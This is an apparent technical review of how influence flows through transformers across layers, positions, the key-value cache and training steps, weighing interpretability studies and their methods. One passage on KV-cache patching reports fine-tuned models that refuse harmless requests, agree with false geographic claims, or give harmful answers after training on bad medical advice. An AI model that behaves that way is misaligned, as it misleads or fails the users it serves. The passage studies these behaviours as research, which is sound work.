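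Real text has no known hidden symbols, so Cagnetta and Acevedo instead used sparse autoencoder features from five language models and counted how many tokens in a row each feature stayed active. Median persistence and total autocorrelation both rose with depth, although persistence levelled off or dipped in the last quarter of the network. Part of the rise in autocorrelation came from each document having its own average state. After they subtracted that average, autocorrelation stopped rising at about the middle of the network.

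They also tested whether the correlations depended on persistent features. For a stretch of text where a feature stayed active, they deleted its direction from every state except the last and recalculated the correlation with the last state. Deleting one persistent feature lowered the correlation by 3 to 13 per cent, depending on the model and the texts. Deleting a feature that was active at the start but did not persist changed it by at most 0.7 per cent, and deleting all active features lowered it by 44 to 68 per cent.

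This is arithmetic on recorded states, though it resembles a causal experiment. The last state keeps its recorded value throughout. Rerunning the model with the edited states would not have changed it either, because all of the states are in the same layer. The result shows which features make up the correlation. Cagnetta and Acevedo leave open whether layers with longer correlations also carry disturbances further along the text. Correlations predict how a physical system at equilibrium responds to a small push, but Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that a transformer is not such a system.

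### Features with a memory

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that training a standard sparse autoencoder, which processes each position separately, amounts to assuming that features at different positions are independent and follow the same distribution. The states of real models violate both assumptions. The correlation at a given lag depends on where in the text it is measured, and the states occupy more dimensions as the text goes on. So a test that pools positions combines data with different statistics, even though the weights are the same at every position.

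Lubana and colleagues also found that a combination of the 500 preceding states could reproduce up to 80 per cent of the variance of the current one. This is weaker evidence of predictability than it sounds, because they fitted the combination to the current state itself. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, even 500 random directions would capture about a quarter of a typical vector's variance. A Granger test would have to predict the current state from past states alone, using coefficients fixed beforehand.

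The paper's own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each state into a part that resembles the context and a part that is new. On stories, the contextual part groups tokens by event, while standard autoencoders mostly group them by word. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the contextual part scored 0.75 for similarity to the slowly changing component of the model's states and 0.18 for the fast-changing component. Standard autoencoders scored about 0.36 and 0.54. The method uses the current state to select which earlier states contribute to the contextual part, so that part is not a forecast either.

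Other methods build persistence into the features themselves. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reserves a group of features in advance for high-level content and trains them to stay similar across nearby tokens. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide how long each feature should last. Feature j has an activation a(t) at each token and a running value m(t), with a learned coefficient λ between 0 and 0.999:

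m(t) = λ · m(t−1) + (1−λ) · a(t)

With λ = 0.5, an activation loses half its weight after one token, and with λ = 0.99, after 69 tokens. After training, most features had short memories and a few had long ones. A simple classifier using only the slowest-decaying features could identify the current subject of a text almost as well as one using features that the researchers had picked with subject labels.

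The formula contains an arrow from m(t−1) to m(t), which both describe the same layer, but the transformer has no such arrow when the text is fixed. The autoencoder summarises how features behave along the text. Its λ measures how long a feature tends to last, which does not show whether the model carries that feature forward.

A control experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that the text is a major source of persistence. They joined sentences from different documents, so each sentence was intact but unrelated to its neighbors. In two models, the signal of a standard autoencoder feature then faded faster after activation than it did in ordinary documents. But the experiment cannot show how much of the persistence comes from attention to earlier sentences, because a model may also attend less to unrelated sentences.

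### Preparation or by-product?

An earlier state can also predict later tokens. It might have caused them if the model generated them during decoding, but not if they belong to a fixed text that someone else wrote. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured such links by compressing groups of states into short codes and calculating the mutual information between codes from the prompt and codes from the reply. The prompt's states were informative about tokens further ahead in some tasks than in others. When the task was mostly local syntax, the information concentrated on the next token. Mutual information is symmetric, though, and cannot distinguish a state that causes a later token from one that only shares a cause with it.

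*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why earlier states hold information that is useful later. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes features at position t that do not help predict the next token but will help at later positions. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only features that help predict the next token, and those features happen to be useful later as well.

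Pre-caching is possible because, when the model makes an error at position 50, the training signal travels back through attention and adjusts the computation at position 10. Wu and colleagues blocked this signal in what they call myopic training. Later positions can still read earlier states, but training no longer rewards an earlier position for being useful to them. If the model performs much worse under myopic training, it needed pre-caching.

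The first experiment used a task that calls for preparation. Each position receives a random number x(n). With probability p, the correct answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers, and otherwise it is x(n) itself. The efficient solution is for each position to compute sin(10x) for its own number, which it doesn't need for its own answer, so that later positions only have to add ten results. At p = 0.3, an ordinary two-layer transformer had an error of 0.003 and a myopic one had an error of 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

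On natural text, the difference was small. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss (its average prediction error) of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept 94 per cent of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues took this as support for the breadcrumbs explanation in small models.

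The gap grew with model size in Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models do more pre-caching. But these runs started from models already trained in the ordinary way, so the gap may partly reflect how hard it is to retrain a large model under a new rule.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. But they stop the signal from later errors at the keys and values, so the matrices that produce these learn only from each token's attention to itself. Wu and colleagues still let later errors train those matrices. Some of the larger gap may therefore come from poorly trained attention.

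Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, circuit sharing. The weights are the same at every position, so a feature that training develops because it helps at one position will appear at others where it has no immediate use. They traced how each kind of training signal contributed to features in a transformer trained on Othello moves. For squares that did not affect the legal next moves, the signal from the next move made no measurable contribution, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both did. The model still represented these squares, but less accurately than the ones it needed immediately.

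The researchers could not repeat Gemma 2 2B's training, so they used interventions. They removed a feature at one position, measured how much the prediction changed at each later position, and divided the total change in later predictions by the change in the next one. A high ratio indicates that the feature mainly serves later tokens. This method is sound for measuring effects along a text because it does not require a maximum lag or confuse a shared cause with an effect.

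Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions ahead from a single state. The features with high ratios contributed less to these predictions than the others did. They regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result is good evidence about what makes ordinary text predictable a few tokens ahead, but it is an average over many features and doesn't rule out preparation for a particular purpose, such as a rhyme.

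### When a model knows the rhyme

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for this kind of preparation in rhyming couplets. For example, a model reads a line ending in "fright" and has to write a second line ending in a rhyme such as "night". The newline between them is a natural place to prepare, because the model has read the word it must rhyme with but has not started the second line.

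They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a single state, to predict the final word of the second line. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes at the newline did much better than probes at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. But on ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies.

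Ma and Rui then used activation patching. They took states from a run whose first line ended in a different sound and inserted them at the newline or at the last word of the first line. If the model uses the information there, its second line should rhyme with the other sound. They patched every layer at one position, and the table gives the share of second lines that then rhymed with the other sound.

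| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. In the other models, the last word of the first line is a common cause. It affects the newline state, which is why the probe works, and it affects the rhyme directly when later positions attend to it. A lag-based test on these states would wrongly suggest, as the probe does, that the newline causes the rhyme, because the newline comes first and predicts it.

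Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time shows that information about the rhyme moves forward along the text as it moves up through the layers. In early layers, patching the last word's state redirected the rhyme, but patching the newline's did not. Around layer 30 this reversed, and at layer 33 patching the newline changed 63 per cent of the rhymes. Most of the information passed through five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, and patching those heads alone changed 57 per cent of the rhymes.

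The experiment used five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast between the models is large. The experiment also doesn't show whether the state at the newline contains a word the model has already chosen or only the sound that the rhyming word must have, because patching would redirect the rhyme in both cases.

### Does a prompt Granger-cause the reply?

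Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, applies Granger causality to whole texts and argues that a prompt Granger-causes a model's reply. In Bai's version, this means that removing the prompt changes the next-token probabilities. The conclusion follows directly from Bai's assumption that the prompt is informative.

Granger's test includes the target's own past, here the part of the reply already written, in both of the predictions it compares. Bai's comparison differs by removing that text along with the prompt, keeping only what the model learned in training. The result therefore combines the prompt's influence with the influence of the earlier part of the reply on what follows.

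Conditioning on the reply so far would change the prompt's Granger score. Suppose a prompt asks for a story in French. Once the model has written ten French words, those words already predict that the next one will be French. The prompt then adds little information about the language, so its Granger score for language is close to zero, even though the prompt is the reason the story is in French.

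Anyone can find out how the prompt affects the output by changing the prompt and running the model again, so no statistical test is necessary. The model's probabilities for a given prompt are the same whether someone observes that prompt or sets it, because the prompt comes from outside and the model has no other input that could act as a hidden common cause.

Bai concludes more broadly that the reasoning of language models amounts to Granger-style prediction. Bai cites Judea Pearl, a founder of modern causal inference, who objects that observational data cannot show what an intervention would do without further assumptions. Pearl's objection concerns what a model can learn about the world from text. Whether the prompt affects the reply is a separate question, which a researcher can still investigate by intervening on the model.

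Bai also sets the maximum lag equal to the context window, from about 8,000 to a million tokens, and describes attention as already computing transfer entropy over that span. The long lag is right for a transformer, but transfer entropy compares a prediction made with the source to one made without it, and a single run of the model produces only one of the two.

### Models that do not run from left to right

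Only the causal mask guarantees that later positions cannot influence earlier ones, and some transformers lack this mask. Bidirectional encoders such as BERT, which are used mainly to classify or search text, let every position attend to every other.

"The old man the boat", a sentence that Lubana and colleagues use, illustrates the difference. Readers first take "man" as a noun, then find that it is the verb. In a causal model, the state at "man" is the same whether the text continues with "the boat" or "sat down", so only later states can reflect the correct reading. In a bidirectional encoder, the state at "man" can depend on the words after it.

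On the grid of 3 layers by 3 positions, a bidirectional encoder has a path between every two states in different layers, for a total of 27 ordered pairs. Depth gives the right direction for all of them. Because influence runs both ways along the text, position doesn't determine the direction for any pair, and a left-to-right lag-based test would miss every effect of a later word on an earlier one.

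Diffusion language models such as LLaDA generate text with this kind of attention. The reply starts as a row of blanks. At each denoising step, the model predicts all the missing tokens at once. The system then keeps some of the predictions, often those with the highest probability, and blanks out the rest again. If it keeps the seventh token at step 1 and the third token at step 4, the seventh token can influence the choice of the third.

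Denoising steps therefore provide a different order, in which every state at one step comes before every state at the next. Within a step, states are ordered by layer but not by position. The steps also meet several requirements of a lag-based test, because the same layer runs at the same position with the same weights at every step, which gives each state a real series of earlier values.

In the basic design, however, those earlier values affect later steps only through the partly filled text, so a test that includes this text doesn't need data from older steps. Because the statistics change from step to step as the blanks fill up, a researcher would have to compare many replies at the same step instead of pooling the steps of one reply.

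## What does the key-value cache carry from past to future?

An ordinary language model also produces its reply in steps, but each step passes on the key-value cache as well as the text. The cache holds the keys and values of every token processed so far, and each step adds to it. If the cache's contents count as the model's state, each new token moves the model to its next state, much as a physical system changes state over time.

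### One cut between past and future

Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, proves that this description is exact. Let X(t) be the keys and values of all layers at positions 1 to t, w(t+1) the next token, and z(t+1) the scores that the model then gives to the candidates for position t+2. Two fixed functions, φ and η, connect them:

X(t+1) = φ( X(t), w(t+1) )

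z(t+1) = η( X(t), w(t+1) )

The proof works up through the layers. Because of the causal mask, a new token doesn't change any existing state, so the model can process it using only the token's own vector and the stored keys and values. It then appends one entry per layer to the cache.

Anything that happens at earlier positions, including an edit to a state, can therefore affect later positions only through the cache or the next token. During decoding, the cache alone doesn't carry all of this influence, because it doesn't store the top layer's output, which affects later positions only through the next token.

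All the states in one layer also form a cut, this time by layer depth. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this to argue that the cache is redundant, since fixed matrices compute every key and value from the residual stream. When they removed the cache from six models and recomputed everything at each step, the models chose the same tokens. But editing the cache still changes the output, because later tokens read the stored entries, not the states they were computed from. A single layer also doesn't separate past from future. The next token is processed from the bottom layer up, and setting the earlier tokens' states at layer 20, for example, doesn't change the entries it reads in lower layers.

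The cache still differs from the state of a physical system. As a pendulum swings, its new position and velocity replace the old ones. A cache keeps its old entries unchanged and grows with each token, by 136 kilobytes in Gemma 3 4B, so X(t) contains X(t−1) and every cache before it. A new token can also read an entry from 10,000 tokens ago as directly as the latest one. One lag is therefore enough for the cache as a whole, but individual entries have no maximum lag.

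X(t) and w(t+1) together determine X(t+1), so a lag-based test that includes both will show no other influence. The same is true of layer depth. The cut is more useful for interventions, because researchers can delete, edit or swap parts of the cache and observe how the model continues.

### What remains after an entry is gone

To save memory, some systems discard the oldest cache entries. Pakniyat's model of long texts assumes that only a limited number of the most recent tokens determine what comes next. This is true if the system recomputes the remaining entries from the remaining text. If it keeps them unchanged, they may still contain information from discarded tokens, because the transformer computed them while those tokens were available.

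DeLise and Cromelin tested whether models can use this information. Their prompts gave a secret code, followed it with several hundred tokens of unrelated text, and then asked for the code. The cache kept only the latest 512 positions. The researchers compared the model's scores for four possible codes, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

One position past the boundary, the final step could still read the code's own entry, and all five models always chose correctly. In the control, the models processed only the last 512 tokens from scratch, and their average accuracy was 24.4 per cent. Two positions past the boundary, the final step could no longer read the code's own entry. A second experiment introduced the code with a longer phrase and tested greater distances.

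| Model | Accuracy two positions past the boundary | Accuracy ten positions past, longer phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the 32 per cent for the smallest model could be luck, but the results for the larger models could not. A token's influence is therefore carried by more than its own entry. Later positions attended to the code while its entry was available, and their own entries now contain enough information to identify it. Deleting a token's entry thus removes less of its influence than deleting the token from the text, and an experimenter who confuses the two will underestimate the token's effect.

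In the hardest test, an early instruction identified the marker that would come before the code. At least 512 tokens of filler separated the instruction from the code, and the code's entry had also left the cache by the end. Muse Glimmer still averaged 62.9 per cent and Mistral 39.9 per cent, while the other three stayed close to chance. Both of the better models normally use sliding-window attention, which may have taught them to pass information along, but they differ from the others in too many ways to be sure that this is the reason. DeLise and Cromelin did not trace which entries carried the code.

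### The same first digit from two different states

An unmodified model always produces the same cache from the same text, apart from rounding, but after an intervention the text alone no longer fully describes the model's state. Huang and Liu (2026) show this in *When Every Choice Is Correct*. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick a whole number from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. When they raised the activation of one MLP unit at the last position before the answer, it answered 15.

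Both runs first produced the digit 1. The researchers stopped the edit before the model processed that digit, so the two runs then had the same visible text and weights. One run produced 7 as the next digit and the other produced 5, and that difference had to come from the cache.

The edited unit is in layer 29 of a network whose layers Huang and Liu number from 0 to 35. Layer 29 computes its keys and values before its MLP runs, so the edit could change only the cache entries of layers 30 to 35 at that one position. The saved caches differed only in those entries. Swapping all the changed entries between the runs swapped their predictions for the second digit exactly, as expected from a cut.

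Layers 32 and 33 accounted for about 68 per cent of the difference between the runs. Swapping only the values in these layers produced 54 per cent of the difference, and swapping only the keys produced 14 per cent. Replacing either the keys or the values can also change what later layers compute, so this split does not separate the effect of changed content from that of changed attention weights.

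These percentages are more informative than the final answers. Huang and Liu measured the log-probability of 7 minus that of 5, which was 0.390 in the original run and −0.030 in the edited run. Swapping the entries of layers 32 and 33 moved this difference by about 0.29 in either direction. This restored 17 in the edited run but did not produce 15 in the original run, which started further from zero, where the preferred digit changes. Someone who counted only changed answers would conclude that these entries mattered in only one direction.

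Huang and Liu chose this prompt because the edit changed its answer. Across 18 prompts, the typical gap between 17 and 15 was about 20 on the same logarithmic scale, 50 times as large as the gap for this prompt. On another prompt, similar edits still shifted the probabilities, but the answer stayed 17. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden difference can persist after an identical token, but it doesn't show how often this changes what a model writes.

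### Behaviour from the cache and from the weights

Swapping caches between two models can separate the effects of how a model processed earlier text from the effects of how it writes its reply. Loos and Eberle (2026) did this in *KV-Cache Patching* with base models and versions fine-tuned on a narrow task. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, and fine-tuned each on 12 tasks.

Four tasks taught conventions, such as replying in German or refusing harmless requests. Four taught dispositions, such as agreeing with false claims about geography or giving harmful answers in general after training on bad medical advice. The last four taught capabilities, such as extracting data into a fixed format or writing out the pronunciation of Georgian words. The researchers then made each model write its reply using the other model's cache, first for all prompt tokens except the last, then for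 the whole prompt, and finally for the reply as well.

| Trained behaviour | Base model with the fine-tuned model's cache | Fine-tuned model with the base model's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions | mostly appear | mostly disappear |
| Dispositions | largely appear once the exchange includes the last prompt token | mostly disappear |
| Capabilities | mostly do not appear | mostly remain |

For example, Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2 per cent of the time, while the base model never did. With the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and reply, the base model gave such answers 4.8 per cent of the time. The general pattern had exceptions. Llama still showed its reasoning even with the base model's cache, and two capabilities got worse when the swap covered the reply as well as the prompt.

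Loos and Eberle also moved the boundary between the two caches one token at a time. Much of the change came at a few positions, especially in the system prompt, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and the last token of the prompt. These tokens were identical in every training example. Fine-tuning may therefore store a behaviour at positions that the model always encounters and that every later token can attend to.

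The division between cache and weights is not entirely clean, because the fine-tuned weights also produced the fine-tuned cache. Here, a behaviour comes from the weights if the fine-tuned weights have to be active while the model writes. The results also do not rule out that a cache can carry capabilities. Loos and Eberle point to work in which researchers trained cache entries specifically for reasoning tasks and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning.

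The learning rate used in fine-tuning also matters. At the standard rate, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 stopped replying in German when it used the base model's cache. At ten times that rate it still replied in German 64 per cent of the time, and at 20 times, 86 per cent. The fine-tuned cache made the base model reply in German 78 to 97 per cent of the time at every rate tested. So the cache was sufficient for the behaviour at every rate, but the fine-tuned models depended on it less when they were trained at higher rates.

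### Why the timing of an edit matters

The effect of editing an entry depends on which tokens have already read it. If a researcher changes h(1,1) during prefill on the grid of 3 layers by 3 positions, the change spreads to h(2,1), h(2,2) and h(2,3), and from there to layer 3.

Suppose the model has already processed positions 1 and 2, and the researcher changes only the stored keys and values that came from h(1,1). Position 3 reads the new entry, but h(2,2) stays the same and still carries the old information to h(3,3). In the causal graph, the first edit changes a state, while this second edit changes only the arrow from h(1,1) to h(2,3) and leaves the state's other effects in place. Clock time matters here only because it determines which arrows the edit can still change.

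In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) used prompts that contained a rule, such as cancelling an order only if its status is "pending", and a field with the order's status. After prefill, Li replaced the field's keys and values with those for another status and kept all the other entries. On a scale from 0 for the old decision to 1 for a complete switch, the result for Llama-3.1-8B was −0.03. Recomputing all the later entries as well raised it to 1. Other models gave similar results, although the field's own entry had a larger effect in Mistral 7B, at 0.14.

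The models had apparently computed the decision during prefill and stored it at later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks. In the Qwen3 and Llama models that Li tested, replacing the entries at the eight most influential later positions produced 74 to 79 per cent of the switch, while replacing eight random ones produced at most 3.5 per cent. To check that these entries held the decision and not a copy of the field, Li kept the field fixed and changed one token of the rule so that the correct decision reversed. Transferring the later entries then completely reversed the model's decision. But when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before deciding, replacing the field's own entry was enough, because the model read the field again.

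*Callo* (2026) explains that editing an early part of a prompt makes all later cache entries out of date, even where the later words are the same. To get exact entries, the system has to repeat prefill from the edited point onwards.

Timing also matters when researchers steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its states. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) distinguishes between steering at every step, during prefill only, and at the last prompt token only. If steering starts with decoding, the prompt's cache entries don't change. The same vector applied during prefill changes the entries of higher layers throughout the prompt, and these keep affecting the reply after the steering stops. Two experiments that use the same vector and layer can therefore give different results.

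*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) proposes changing the stored keys and values once, after prefill. The model does not process these entries again, so the change cannot build up from layer to layer, as repeated changes to the states can. Such an edit may be easier to control, but Li's results suggest that it will miss any conclusion the model has already copied elsewhere.

### Layers that overwrite their state

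Position behaves much more like time in models that replace the cache with a state of fixed size. In a simple recurrent network, which *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) compares with transformers, the state s(t) depends on the current token y(t) and on the previous state in the same layer:

s(t) = tanh( W_s s(t−1) + W_y y(t) + b )

W_s and W_y are learned matrices, b is a learned vector, and tanh is a function that maps every number to one between −1 and 1. If three such layers process three positions, one state can affect another if the second is in the same or a higher layer and at the same or a later position. This rule orders 27 of the 36 pairs of states, compared with 18 in a transformer on a fixed text. There are also 27 pairs of states at different positions, and the rule orders 18 of them, compared with nine in the transformer.

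Linear attention is a compromise between the two designs. It leaves out the softmax, so a running sum can take the place of the cache. *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) gives the update as:

S(t) = S(t−1) + k(t)ᵀ v(t)

o(t) = q(t) S(t)

Here k(t), v(t) and q(t) are the key, value and query at position t, and o(t) is the output. S(t) is a matrix that stays the same size however long the text becomes.

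S(t−1) directly affects S(t) in the same layer, by the same rule at every position, so S has the kind of past that a lag-based test needs. The residual stream still lacks such a past because each key and value comes from the layer below, so h(2,1) has no more effect on h(2,2) than in an ordinary transformer. A test for influence along the text should therefore use S as its variable. One lag of S and the current input from the layer below would cover everything that can affect the next value of S. As with the cache, the test would have to leave out some of this information to find any influence.

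A fixed-size matrix can hold only a limited amount, so newer versions overwrite what the matrix already holds for a similar key, or let old content fade. Fading gives influence a typical lag, which it does not have in ordinary attention.

The fixed size also limits interventions. A cache has a separate entry for each token, but S mixes all the tokens together, so a researcher cannot simply remove one token's share. In Qwen3.5-4B, where 24 of the 32 layers use a form of linear attention, Loos and Eberle exchanged the whole state at the chosen boundary, and the model continued from it. Conventions and dispositions mostly moved with the state, as they had with the cache in the other two models.

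### Feeding the top layer back into the bottom

Some models keep the cache and add a path from the top of the network back to the bottom. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the top-layer state at one position with the vector of the next token and use the result as the next input. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, do this by addition:

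u(t) = e(t) + W · rms( h(L,t−1) )

The input u(t) replaces the token's own vector e(t), W is a learned matrix, and rms rescales the state. The cut between past and future now consists of the cache, the next token and one more vector, h(L,t−1).

This vector orders all 36 pairs of states on the small grid, even when the text is fixed, because h(3,1) reaches h(1,2) without passing through a sampled token. Unlike a recurrent network, however, the model does not overwrite its past. Wang and colleagues note that every earlier state remains readable in the cache.

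An exact prefill would now have to finish each position before starting the next. To avoid this during training, both groups run the whole text through the network more than once, and each pass uses the top-layer states from the previous pass. After k passes, the top state at position t can influence inputs through the feedback path only as far as position t+k−1. Training therefore uses a different causal graph from decoding, where the feedback continues from token to token without limit.

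In *The Temporal Residual*, Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) found that this difference can mislead researchers. They gave a pretrained 4.2-billion-parameter model a second residual stream, which carries a state from each token to the next, and compared eight ways of training it. The version trained with two passes had the lowest prediction error of the eight when they measured it with two passes, but the highest with eight, which is closer to decoding. When it generated text, it solved no more competition mathematics problems than a model without the second stream.

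Feedback also lets models reason without words. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) describes a method called Coconut, in which the previous output state replaces the token as the next input and later steps read earlier ones through the cache. CODI, a related method, first passes the state through a small network. *T^2MLR* (2026) keeps the tokens and sends a middle-layer state to an earlier middle layer.

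Cai and colleagues trained their model with meaningless filler tokens in place of part of its written reasoning. It then solved 21 per cent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems when it answered immediately, and 40 per cent after 1,000 filler tokens. A standard model with the same training gained nothing from the filler, and neither did their model when they set its carried state to zero. The gain therefore depends on the carried state, but setting that state to zero also changes the entries that later tokens add to the cache, so the intermediate results could be in the carried state or in the cache.

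Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, looked for where the cache holds intermediate results by swapping parts of it between problems in models that reason without words. In one of their examples, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13 balls in total. In another problem, 11 red balls are left. If the part of the cache moved from the second problem into the first carries the 11, the model should add the 8 blue balls and answer 19.

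In a small CODI model based on GPT-2, transplanting only the values that layers 8 and 9 stored during the wordless steps made the new answer the most likely candidate in 88 to 91 per cent of cases. Transplanting only the keys or only the current state had much less effect. The information was also spread over several steps. Transplanting the values from only the last step worked 20 per cent of the time, while transplanting those from the last three or more steps worked at least 98 per cent of the time.

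The larger models that could do the tasks, with 8 billion parameters, gave a different result. Transplanting entries from the wordless steps never produced the new answer, but transplanting the prompt's entries almost always did, even when done before the first wordless step. These models may have finished the calculation while reading the prompt, or gone back to the prompt's entries when answering.

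Ding and colleagues also trained three new versions of the small model. All solved the original problems well, but transplanting the values from layers 8 and 9 produced the new answer in only 5 to 14 per cent of cases. Transplanting the whole cache did so in about 87 to 91 per cent, far more often than transplanting only the prompt's entries or only those from the wordless steps. The remaining cases may depend on the current state, which is also part of the cut in a model with feedback.

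## Can training steps stand in for time?

Depth, position and the cache all describe a network whose weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights, and its steps must run in sequence because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. In prefill, by contrast, engineers can choose the order in which states are computed.

The order of training steps can explain how a mechanism came to exist, but not how it acts on a given text. After training, the final weights and the text determine every state in the network, so two training runs that ended with identical weights would give identical networks, whatever their histories.

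### What one step passes to the next

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write the simplest form of a training step as:

θ(k) = θ(k−1) − η · ∇L( θ(k−1), B(k) )

θ(k) is all the weights after step k, B(k) is the batch of text used in that step, and L is the loss, or prediction error. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction.

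Language models usually train with Adam or a variant of it, an optimiser that also stores two running averages for each weight. With g(k) for the gradient, and leaving out some small corrections, the update is:

m(k) = β₁ m(k−1) + (1−β₁) g(k)

v(k) = β₂ v(k−1) + (1−β₂) g(k)²

θ(k) = θ(k−1) − η · m(k) / √v(k)

Everything before the end of step k can affect later weights only through the weights θ(k) and the optimizer's running averages m(k) and v(k), so these three form the cut between past and future training. The later batches and the learning rate come from outside, as the tokens of a prompt do. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) uses the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. At these settings, a gradient loses half its influence on m after about 7 steps and on v after about 690. The weights alone are therefore not a complete cut, and resuming training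 from only the saved weights will produce a different run.

Components have a history across training steps that they lack across layers. Head 5 of layer 8, for example, exists at every step, and each update changes its weights slightly. But as with layer depth and the cache, a lag-based test that includes the whole cut and the next batch will find no other influence.

Ordering events by training step also loses the order of the layers. Backpropagation passes the error at the output back through the network, so the change to a weight in layer 1 depends on the weights in layer 30. The change to a weight in layer 30 also depends on the weights in layer 1, through the states that layer 1 helped produce. Almost any weight can therefore affect any other within one step.

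### Transfer entropy between training samples

Moldovan and colleagues, who use transfer entropy to look for causal relationships between neurons, take the position of a sample in the training sequence as time. They record the outputs of two neurons in adjacent layers for each sample and convert each output to 1 or 0, depending on whether it exceeds a threshold. If D is the neuron in the lower layer and U the one in the upper layer, their score for sample n is:

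T(U→D) = I( D(n+1); U(n) | D(n) )

The network's connection runs from D to U within a single sample. D(n) helps determine U(n), while D(n+1) responds to a new sample. At a lag of one sample, U can affect D only through the weight update. U's output contributes to the gradient, and the gradient changes the weights that D depends on. That route involves the whole network, so the score does not measure the connection that Moldovan and colleagues assign it to.

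Suppose the samples are coin flips, D outputs the current flip, and U copies D. Overwriting D always changes U, but with fixed weights the score is zero in both directions because each flip is independent of the last. Now suppose the samples arrive in long runs of one class, U identifies the class perfectly, and D is right 80 per cent of the time. U(n) then helps predict D(n+1), so the score from U to D is positive. Shuffling the samples would return the score to zero without changing the network.

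In the original method, the weights change after every sample, so U's output on one sample can affect D's output on the next through the weight update. Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024), in *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, extend the method to image classifiers that update once per batch. For the CIFAR-10 images, they calculate scores over windows of 100 samples, with batches of 500. The weights stay the same within a batch, so this effect is impossible there. They explain the direction of causation by the order of the layers, since a layer's output precedes the next layer's input, but the formula uses the order of the samples.

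Both papers report faster training. The original method multiplies each weight's update by 1 − T. It needed an average of 62 passes through the data to learn the XOR function, a small problem, compared with 250 for ordinary training. It also needed fewer passes on all ten standard datasets, but its average accuracy was higher on only six.

A change in step size could explain much of this. Transfer entropy between binary series lies between zero and one bit, yet Moldovan and colleagues report scores as extreme as −6 and 6. A score of −6 makes a step seven times as large, and a score of 6 reverses it and makes it five times as large. On the XOR problem, both methods used a learning rate of 0.025, although ordinary training converged faster at about 0.1. For the ten datasets, Moldovan and colleagues chose the rate that suited ordinary training, but they counted only the passes in the second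 stage of training, leaving out the first stage, which calculated the scores. Giving every connection the same fixed score would help separate the effect of step size from that of the scores. Moldovan and colleagues list this control but give no figures for it.

In the image classifiers, the scores reduced the number of passes on four of five datasets but increased the total time on four of five.

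| Dataset | Passes with scores | Passes without | Total time with scores | Total time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 6 | 10,550 s | 492 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23 | 28 | 1,720 s | 1,162 s |
| STL-10 | 5 | 7 | 128 s | 53 s |
| SVHN | 9 | 11 | 4,587 s | 5,369 s |
| USPS | 3 | 3 | 1,138 s | 102 s |

This version multiplies the weights by a matrix built from the scores, regardless of the error. It may work as a general stabiliser, like weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Moldovan and colleagues call the term a smoothing factor and found that accuracy improved even when they used only a random tenth of the neurons.

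A more recent measure, in *From Entropy Rate to Redundancy*, tracks uncertainty across layers and across passes through the training data. Researchers used a score derived from it, which measures how well neighbouring layers predict a given layer, to choose layers to remove. Removing a layer is an intervention, so the choice can be good even if the score doesn't measure cause and effect.

### Induction heads and the evidence from timing

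Researchers more often use training order informally. If an internal structure appears just before or together with an ability, they infer that the structure produces the ability. The best-known example is induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Given the tokens A B C A B, a head in an earlier layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the state at C records that B came before it. At the second B, an induction head uses that record to attend to C and raises the probability that C comes next.

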